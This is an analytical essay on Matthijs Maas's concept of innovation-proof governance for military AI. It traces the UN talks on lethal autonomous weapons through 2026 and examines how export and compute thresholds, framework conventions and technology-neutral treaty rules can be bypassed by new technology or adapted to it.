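# Matthijs Maas on Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI

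## The 2019 article and the debate on autonomous weapons

Innovation-proof governance is the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's term for governance that can withstand or adapt to future developments in the technology it covers. He set out the idea for military artificial intelligence (AI) in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019). At the time, much of the international debate on military AI concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems, roughly meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Many participants wanted a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over these weapons. Maas argued that innovation would give armed forces many other troubling uses for AI, so new technology could bypass rules that aim only at keeping people in control of autonomous weapons.

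*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, by the risk analyst Kyle Volpi Hiebert (2026), cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in their operations in Iran. The model ran inside the Maven Smart System, a military decision-making platform, and its tasks included intelligence assessments, planning strikes and gaming out battlefield situations. A language model in that role does not fire weapons, so a treaty on weapons that attack by themselves would probably not cover it, although its output may influence who is attacked.

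### Publication and author

The article appeared in June 2019 in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, volume 10, issue 1, pages 129–157. Records give two versions of its title. The University of Copenhagen's research portal and the reference list of *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, have "Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?". The reference list of *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has "Innovation-Proof Global Governance for Military Artificial Intelligence?". The literature index X-MOL, which dates the article to 9 June, has a Chinese translation of the title that also contains the word "global". Since such indexes usually copy publishers' data, the longer title is probably the journal's own. The journal, volume and page numbers match, so both titles refer to the same article. Both versions have the subtitle "How I learned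 to stop worrying and love the bot", after Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*.

Maas wrote the 2019 article at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Law, where he submitted his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, in September 2020. He is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). His LawAI staff page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, also lists an associate fellowship at a Cambridge research centre and a 2025 book on global AI governance.

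### Regimes, arms control and the law of war

Maas asks about international regimes, the principles, norms, rules and procedures that states share in one area of international relations. A regime is usually wider than any single treaty. For example, the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons centres on a treaty but also includes international inspections, agreements among exporters of nuclear equipment, and a shared expectation that most countries will not have nuclear weapons.

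An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit the weapons they develop, possess, deploy or use. Some treaties cap the number of weapons, and others ban a whole class of them. Many depend on verification, because a state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same.

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties apply to every weapon, including weapons nobody had imagined when states wrote the rules. States that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must also check, under its Article 36, whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. Governments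 that see no need for new rules on autonomous weapons rely heavily on this body of law.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty at the centre of the autonomous weapons debate, draws on both traditions. It restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework convention, meaning that the main treaty sets general duties and procedures and leaves the detailed rules to protocols. So far it has five protocols, each on one type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Campaigners hoped that a sixth would cover autonomous weapons.

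### Ten years of talks about definitions

*Architecture Without an Architect?*, the law professor Simon Chesterman's (2026) review of Maas's book, traces the first campaigning on autonomous weapons to about 2009 and the creation of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In 2013 a UN Special Rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons. That year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's member states told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject. Discussions under the convention began in 2014. The convention's Fifth Review Conference then established a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met annually since 2017.

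The group made slow progress. Chesterman attributes this particularly to disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system and what counts as meaningful human control. He also observes that the more capable states were of deploying such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. This suggests that the disputes were only partly about definitions, since a state that wants no new rules can always raise another objection to a definition.

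Still, autonomous weapons are hard to define. Navies have long had defensive guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and a broad definition would cover them. A very narrow one might cover only machines that no army has yet built. By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a definition between these extremes. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention ..." in those tasks. The draft adds that a weapon may still be a LAWS when a person has set the parameters of its targets.

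Meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people must keep real control over the use of force by such weapons, proved harder to define because it is unclear what counts as "real". An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target, and no idea why the software chose it, has only nominal control. Cian Westmoreland (2026), in *A Blueprint for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes three tests to distinguish real control from nominal control. The operator must know enough to make a decision. The operator must also have time to think and access to evidence against the strike. Finally, the operator's input must materially shape what happens, which rules out merely endorsing a recommendation the machine has already computed.

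The experts' draft avoided the phrase and used "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which leaves more room for the degree of control to vary with the circumstances. Both expressions were still in use at an informal consultation in January 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, reports that one delegation wanted a ban on systems that do not allow for control under either name.

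Maas's doubts about the standard went beyond its vagueness. In a second article from the same year, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he drew lessons from nuclear weapons. One was that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that occur in complex, tightly linked systems even when nobody has been careless. He concluded that assurances of meaningful human control are therefore "largely inadequate". This objection is separate from the one about bypassing, because even if a rule covered exactly the right weapons, operators could still be unable to exercise the control it was meant to guarantee.

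### The agreement of September 2026

In 2023 the member states gave the expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The mandate left open whether that agreement would be a treaty or something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work, and from 2024 the group argued over successive versions of one draft. Olivia Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters in March that the text under discussion was non-binding and that its supporters hoped it would lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations.

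The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and it adopted a report by consensus on the final day. In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-made transcript of that meeting. He called the result "monumental" and said the agreed elements include a characterization of LAWS, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and provisions on responsibility.

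In den Bosch also told the meeting that the characterization "seeks to withstand the test of time", so the negotiators had something like Maas's concern in mind. The December draft gives In den Bosch's claim some support. It defines LAWS by what they do and does not name a technology, so using a new kind of algorithm would not by itself take a weapon outside the definition. But the definition may be too narrow. Westmoreland warned just before the session that the draft could formally exclude decision-support systems, the software that helps people choose targets, and that this is where algorithms influence targeting most pervasively. He advised delegations to leave these systems unmentioned, because later protocols could address them if the text was silent but could not undo an exclusion. If he is right, the definition would continue to cover autonomous weapons as they improve, but would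 do a poor job of covering the military uses of AI that Maas thought the debate was missing.

At the preparatory meeting, Austria said that the outcome fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the member states to move straight to negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It believed that existing international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The United Kingdom and China welcomed the consensus and looked forward to a new mandate.

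### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

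The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the states did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and many governments had sought.

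Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the last two days. The proposal at the start of the week was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody present seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. The verb "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" were still in the text at about two in the morning, but both had been removed by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he openly criticises Moscow and Washington. However, Reuters confirms his main points: there was a night of argument over a handful of words, Russian opposition weakened the outcome, and there was no decision on whether future measures will be legally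 binding.

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, hailed the result as a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Maas started from a similar concern, but he worried less about the speed of diplomacy than about what the rules would cover. Even if the conference had agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, its subject would still have been LAWS. As long as the consensus rule stands, a definition that states agree on in 2028 will be hard to widen later.

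Governments discuss other military uses of AI elsewhere, mainly at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. These summits produce political declarations but no treaties, and support for the declarations has shrunk. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its successor, and that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused. The broader discussion Maas wanted therefore exists, but it has even less legal force than the narrower one on autonomous weapons.

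### The article's line of argument

Maas begins with a typology of how military AI can disrupt international law. Disruption is direct when a new capability does not fit the categories of existing rules, and indirect when it changes the risks, or the incentives or values of states, that those rules are based on. He then considers two possible objections to the idea of innovation-proof governance and examines the advantages and shortcomings of three approaches to it.

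Maas suggests considerations for governance strategies that seek to keep military AI "lawful, ethical, stabilizing, and safe", but he offers no definitive blueprint. Stability is the goal furthest from the Geneva agenda, since AI could make war between states more likely even if every weapon had an attentive human operator.

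## How new technology undoes existing rules

An imaginary treaty that caps each side's nuclear missiles can illustrate both direct and indirect disruption in Maas's typology. If one side builds something between a missile and a drone, lawyers will argue over whether it counts towards the cap, which is direct disruption. If new sensors let each side find the other's hidden missiles, the disruption is indirect. Every missile still counts towards the cap, but the permitted number may no longer be enough to survive a first strike, and redefining "missile" would not fix that.

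### Targeting software

Software that recommends targets is a useful example of direct disruption because armies already use it. The software searches drone footage, intercepted calls and other intelligence for people or objects that match a pattern associated with the enemy. It ranks the matches and sends the top ones to an officer, who approves or rejects each strike. A separate crew then carries out the approved strikes.

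Under the Geneva experts' draft, a system counts as a LAWS only if it identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention. Targeting software identifies targets and arguably selects them, since the officer sees only the few it ranks highly out of many thousands of possibilities. But it does not engage them, and a person intervenes before every strike. The software therefore falls outside the definition, even if its rankings largely determine whom the army attacks.

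The problem gets worse as the number of recommendations grows. Suppose a team of analysts used to find ten targets in a ten-hour shift, which gave its commanding officer an hour to examine each. With the software, the officer receives 200 targets and has three minutes for each. The officer now contributes much less to each decision, but the legal classification is the same.

A government could try to close this gap by arguing that a hurried approval does not count as an "intervention", since the draft does not specify how much the operator must do. However, a government that uses such software could argue the opposite, and the plainer reading of the text would support that argument.

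Existing law has a similar gap. Article 36 weapons reviews cover any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but lawyers disagree over whether software that only gives advice counts as one. The law of war governs each strike either way, but an army might never have to review the software that proposed it.

Categories can also be too broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing frameworks for not distinguishing autonomous weapons based on modern AI from conventional ones. An older naval gun may follow fixed instructions that an engineer can read, whereas a system trained on data can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. The paper proposes a separate, behaviour-based definition for weapons whose use of modern AI creates new risks. This would help regulators focus on the newer systems, but because the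 definition covers only weapons, it would probably still leave out software that only makes recommendations.

### Changed risks, incentives and values

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 to illustrate how military AI could change the risks. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused a sudden collapse, and military systems could interact in a similar way. One state's software might classify a rival's exercise as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher state of alert. The rival's software might then classify that alert as a threat and recommend a response. This could happen even if both programs had passed a legal review and people had approved every step. Rules for reviewing one weapon at a time would not address a danger that comes from the interaction between systems.

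After the crash, stock markets introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and the Center suggests something similar for military AI. The comparison is weaker here because an exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, while no authority can stop two hostile armies that way. The escalation risk itself also rests on analogy so far, since no known war has started this way.

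A state's incentives change when it comes to believe that a limit puts it at a disadvantage. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre argues that competition may push armed forces to take people out of these decisions even if they do not want to. In that case, states would abandon a rule requiring human control even if it were clear and accurately worded.

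An expected capability can affect incentives before anyone has built it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discusses a claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a preventive strike. She presents this as an example of hype about AI and deterrence, but leaders who believed the claim would have a reason to act whether or not it was true.

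Good evidence that technology changes values is harder to find. Officers who work with a system every day may come to accept practices they once found objectionable, but politics can have the same effect. Hiebert quotes the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and argues that this outlook feeds a desire for unrestricted access to AI weapons. In this example, the change in values drives the demand for technology, whereas Maas's typology describes a new capability changing the values of the states developing it.

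### The supercomputer thresholds

A rule based on a number can go out of date even if everyone agrees on what the rule means. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export powerful computers, which foreign governments could use for military purposes such as simulating nuclear tests. It measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or million theoretical operations per second.

Maas records in a footnote to his 2025 book that the government then revised its "supercomputer" thresholds six times in under a decade, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001. This was a rise of about 436-fold, equivalent to doubling roughly every 14 months. He summarises the footnote in his blog post *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*.

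*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a detailed history written for the US Congress, dates the first threshold to 1992. From 1996 the rules divided countries into tiers, and the later figures below are the limits for civilian buyers in the tier that included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

| Date of change | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the first threshold |
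|---|---:|---:|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The first and last figures are not quite comparable, since the original threshold applied to exports generally and the later ones only to this group of countries. The controls loosened even more for close allies, because most sales to them no longer needed a licence.

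The government had to raise the threshold because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2004 most new desktops ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that originally defined a supercomputer.

However, as the limit rose to follow the market, it stopped reflecting which computers were dangerous. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer running at 958 MTOPS. In 2001 a computer that powerful was far below the threshold, though a foreign military could still have used it for the same kind of work.

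Congress's auditors criticised the Clinton administration for basing its increases on the availability of computing power without clearly identifying which security interests the controls should protect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the justification for the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, again focused on availability. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a new Intel chip reportedly prompted that change. A popular server with 32 of these chips would have run at about 190,000 MTOPS, so the new limit allowed companies to sell it.

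The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also became outdated. It worked best for single machines, but by the 1990s users could get much more power by linking many cheap computers into a cluster. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this with lower-end machines. The controls were therefore becoming too strict for individual computers and too loose for clusters.

Legislation also made the rule harder to change. A law for the 1998 fiscal year delayed any new threshold for notifying the government of certain exports until six months after the President had justified it to Congress in writing. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the law required it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a different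 measure of computing power in December 2005. According to GAO, President Bush adopted a new threshold and a new formula two months later.

All this happened in one country, which could revise its own rules. If the 195 MTOPS limit had been part of a treaty whose amendments required every member's consent, revising it six times in ten years would have been very difficult.

Companies can also design products to fit under a threshold, as happened with more recent controls. After the US limited chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia and other chip designers legally developed new chips just below the thresholds and kept selling to China, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The US government believed that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it rewrote the rule in 2023.

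### Training compute

AI regulation now has its own version of the supercomputer threshold. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a fixed amount or speed of computation. The best-known one for AI is 10^26 operations over a model's entire training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used it to trigger reporting to the government, and California's SB 53 also uses it. Regulators chose training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) noted that no known model had yet exceeded the threshold.

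The relationship between computation and capability is not stable, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is the capability score, F is the number of training operations, k is the gain from additional computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms.

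To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so differences in their scores should mainly reflect computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer therefore needs about one-sixth of the computation to reach the same score a year later, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

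At that rate, the same capability needs one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. If a model needed 10^26 operations to acquire a worrying ability when the law passed, a new model could acquire it two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24. The new model would be far below the threshold, so its developer would break no rule.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fifty-fold improvement each year, so the two-year factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2,500. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models, which they did not have enough data to test.

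Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem is real. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, and that the company had been recommending since June that it be lowered to 10^25, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

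McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. But if efficiency does improve sixfold a year, developers would make up for a tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

Regulators had to keep raising the MTOPS limit for supercomputers as hardware improved, but they would have to keep lowering a training-compute threshold to cover the same capability. Companies can also spend more on each training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computation used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold may therefore cover more of the largest new models while missing smaller ones with abilities that once worried lawmakers.

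In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying who uses large amounts of computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models could still be true if the strongest ones had used more.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a more general defence of compute limits. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, so those developers will probably stay ahead. An agreement could therefore focus on the moving frontier instead of trying to hold capabilities at a fixed level. This is a good reply if the main worry is the capabilities of the most advanced systems. It is less convincing for military uses that become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, since software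 can recommend thousands of targets without being the most advanced in the world.

### The warning and later events

The wars since 2019 support Maas's claim that autonomous weapons were only part of the problem. Claude was reportedly used in US operations against Iran, and cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* cites work on Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Both controversies are about software that informs human decisions.

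Maas's claim was mostly a correct judgement about what other people were neglecting, and less of a prediction than it may seem. The Pentagon started Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, in 2017, and its first task was to analyse drone footage. When Maas published his article two years later, he could already see the beginnings of military decision support.

The wars have not tested Maas's more specific warning that new technology would bypass narrow rules, because there was no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Armies therefore did not choose decision-support software to escape one. It is also unclear whether a broader debate would have produced better rules, since several powerful states opposed even a narrow treaty.

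Diplomacy has moved in the direction Maas recommended. In 2024 War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, described a US-backed declaration as the first international agreement on the military use of AI, although it was not legally binding. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), resolution 78/241 of December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views about those weapons. A year later the Assembly adopted a broader resolution, 79/239, which asked for states' views on the opportunities and challenges of AI in the military domain, with a specific focus on areas other than LAWS.

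That request for governments' views comes close to officially endorsing Maas's complaint that the debate was too narrow. The resolution also affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including development and testing as well as use in battle. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the request does not restrict what their armies do. The Assembly widened the discussion but created no rule, so the resolution cannot show whether rules with broader coverage withstand innovation any better.

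There is also little direct evidence about incentives. Hiebert argues that the United States and China are abandoning efforts to restrain autonomous weapons, as one would expect if military competition were making restraint less attractive. But the American position also changed with the government in Washington, and the two causes are difficult to separate. A clearer test would be a state withdrawing from a binding limit on military AI because a rival had fielded something new, but states have not yet agreed on such a limit.

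## Designing rules that outlast the technology

Maas's term "innovation-proof governance" covers both resilient and adaptive rules. A resilient rule still works after the technology changes, without anyone rewriting it. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, applies to drones just as it did to rifles. An adaptive rule comes with a practical way to rewrite it.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one international body should govern AI or many institutions should share the work. They cite Maas's 2019 article when discussing brittleness, an institution's tendency to fail because it cannot adapt when circumstances change.

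### Centralisation and brittleness

A central institution has some advantages. Countries pay for one secretariat and attend one set of meetings, and a powerful body can influence rules outside its own field. Cihon and colleagues note, for example, that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization.

The drawbacks of a centralised body are slowness and rigidity. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The features that keep an institution stable can also stop it from responding to problems outside its original mission. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its rule-making in the 1990s. Lobbyists also have only one body to influence. A decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail to adapt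 at once, although powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to every forum and may capture the system anyway.

Cihon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that brittleness is not inherent in centralisation and "depends far more on institutional design details". The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a single central treaty with two procedures for changing its rules, one much faster than the other. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its lists, and the result binds all of them. To add a new chemical, they need a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

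The difference mattered when manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not damage the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and the protocol had encouraged their use. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination between environmental treaties. The protocol's design probably also contributed, because HFCs were not on its lists and members could not use the quick procedure to restrict them. Members did not agree to phase them down until 2016, through an amendment.

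Ozone was also politically easier to regulate than arms, because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could sell the substitutes. Even a good amendment procedure does little if states do not want to use it.

### Four tools for changing the rules

Cihon and colleagues name four tools that can support continuing reform: periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, principles-based regulation and sunset clauses. They write that such approaches have often worked, but the record in arms control is mixed.

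Under periodic renegotiation, a treaty's members meet on a fixed schedule, such as every five years, and decide together whether to revise the text. If they cannot agree, the old text stays in force, however outdated it is. The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was one such scheduled opportunity, and a few opponents were enough to remove the word "negotiate" from its mandate.

Renegotiation also tends to slow as membership grows. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Some of the extra time reflects a harder agenda, though a treaty on military AI would also have a hard agenda.

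A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the members renew it. The US–Russian treaty New START capped long-range nuclear weapons for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. Two days before it would have expired, the two governments agreed to extend it. It lapsed in February 2026 without a successor.

A deadline can also strengthen a regime. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win new commitments on disarmament. A sunset clause is probably best for details that will become outdated, such as a compute threshold. It is a poor choice for a basic prohibition, because a state that never liked the rule can wait for it to expire.

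Principles-based regulation can adapt without a scheduled review. The law states a broad duty, and someone works out what it requires in each new case. In domestic law this is usually a regulator or a court, but in war it is mostly the armed forces' own lawyers, who decide whether a strike's expected harm to civilians is "excessive". Governments can therefore gradually interpret the law in their own favour over decades without changing its wording.

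Modular expansion means adding separate agreements, each of which states can choose whether to join. Cihon and colleagues mention a suggestion to split military AI into separate treaties on testing standards for LAWS, on liability, and on limits to how forces use the weapons. Powerful states might then accept at least some of the treaties. The risk is that they would accept the testing standards but refuse the limits on use.

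### Framework conventions

The framework convention is the best-known form of modular expansion. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas assess whether one could work for AI. They say such a convention usually contains a statement of objectives, broad duties that bind members even before the details are settled, and permanent bodies to coordinate enforcement and negotiate protocols.

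This structure suits a technology that is hard to predict. Villalobos and Maas refer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to regulate early, when least is known about its effects, and hardest later, when the effects are clear. A framework convention lets states commit early and settle the details when they know more. A detailed treaty could lock in today's understanding for decades, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

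The price is vagueness at the start and often a long wait for anything more precise. Villalobos and Maas compare when several parent treaties and their later agreements entered into force:

| Parent treaty | Later agreement | Time between entry into force |
|---|---|---:|
| Climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biodiversity convention | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
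| Biodiversity convention | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone convention | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

The ozone case shows that the delay is not inevitable. But Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, the protocols will be hard to negotiate for the same reason a detailed treaty was. Some states may also ratify the vague parent treaty without joining the protocols that give it substance.

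The CCW has a mixed record. It started with three protocols in 1980 and added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and another on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but none since. In 1997, governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on the CCW and agreed on a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Some campaigners want a separate treaty for autonomous weapons too.

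Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid. The parent treaty would contain specific, binding rules wherever states already agree, and leave only the disputed or uncertain questions for later. It would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and set up at least a basic verification system from the start. It could also reward compliance, for example by limiting access to markets or to some of the benefits of AI to states that comply. Such rewards may be less effective for military AI, since the states with the most advanced systems least need other countries' technology.

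The specific part could, for example, cover the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Chesterman reports that Maas, in his 2025 book, describes a red line in this area as apparently gaining traction.

Villalobos and Maas cite the Basel Convention on hazardous waste as one precedent for a hybrid. It regulated shipments in detail and left liability for a later protocol. The protocol also shows the risk of leaving issues for later, because states adopted it in 1999 but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, already has a framework convention on AI, but the convention makes an exception for national defence.

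### A purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a resilient rule with an adaptive one. The resilient rule is its definition of a chemical weapon, which covers any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or research and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The adaptive rule consists of three lists of known chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

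Suppose a military laboratory invents a new nerve agent. The definition covers it immediately because the laboratory intends it as a weapon, but the lists don't include it. The government therefore has no specific duty to declare it, and routine inspections are not designed to find it. Inspectors could still investigate if another member formally accused the government of cheating, but that member would first need grounds for suspicion.

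Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok nerve agents by the 1980s, but the agents were still not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The agent they used was nevertheless a chemical weapon under the convention's definition, which needed no update. The convention's members agreed to list several families of Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and decades after the agents were invented.

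Even so, the lists were easier to change than most treaties. A technical change to them takes effect without new ratifications if the convention's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. In this case the conference reached consensus.

One weakness of the definition is that governments can disagree about purpose. Law enforcement is one of the permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 100 hostages died. It was unclear whether the law enforcement exception covered this until 2021, when the members voted, with Russia opposed, that it does not extend to spraying such chemicals as aerosols.

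States could write a similar treaty for military AI. A general rule might cover any software that an armed force uses to choose human targets, whatever the technique. A technical committee might also keep a list of systems that governments must report. A new kind of model would fall under the general rule as soon as an army used it to choose human targets, and the committee could add it to the list later.

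Inspection would be much harder, however. Chemical inspectors can test samples in a laboratory and judge their purpose partly from the quantity found. A few grams of a nerve agent may be for testing protective clothing, but several tonnes are not. Software has no comparable quantity, since one copy can serve a whole army and copying it takes little time. The same language model can summarise supply reports in one office and rank targets in another. The two uses may differ only in the instructions and intelligence data that operators give the model, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

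Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a trained model does from its files. They would have to test it, ideally in conditions like those of a real operation, and the operators could install a different version the next day. Data centres and chips are easier to inspect because they are physical, but inspectors would learn how much computing an army can do and very little about what it is for. A military AI treaty could therefore copy the convention's definition fairly well, but its lists would be much less useful without reliable inspections.

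### The dispute over technology-neutral rules

The convention's definition is a technology-neutral rule, which names an effect, purpose or conduct rather than a particular technology. The main argument for such rules is that specific wording goes out of date. Chesterman cites maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and traffic laws that make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Their drafters probably did not think they were making a choice about technology, but the wording became a problem for autonomous ships and cars.

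Broad wording can also prohibit too much. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorised access to computers, written in the 1980s, was general enough to survive the arrival of the web. But Chesterman writes that, read literally, it put people at risk of jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on a company computer. The US Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. States rarely give an international court the power to do this for an arms control treaty, so disagreements over broad wording can go unresolved for much longer.

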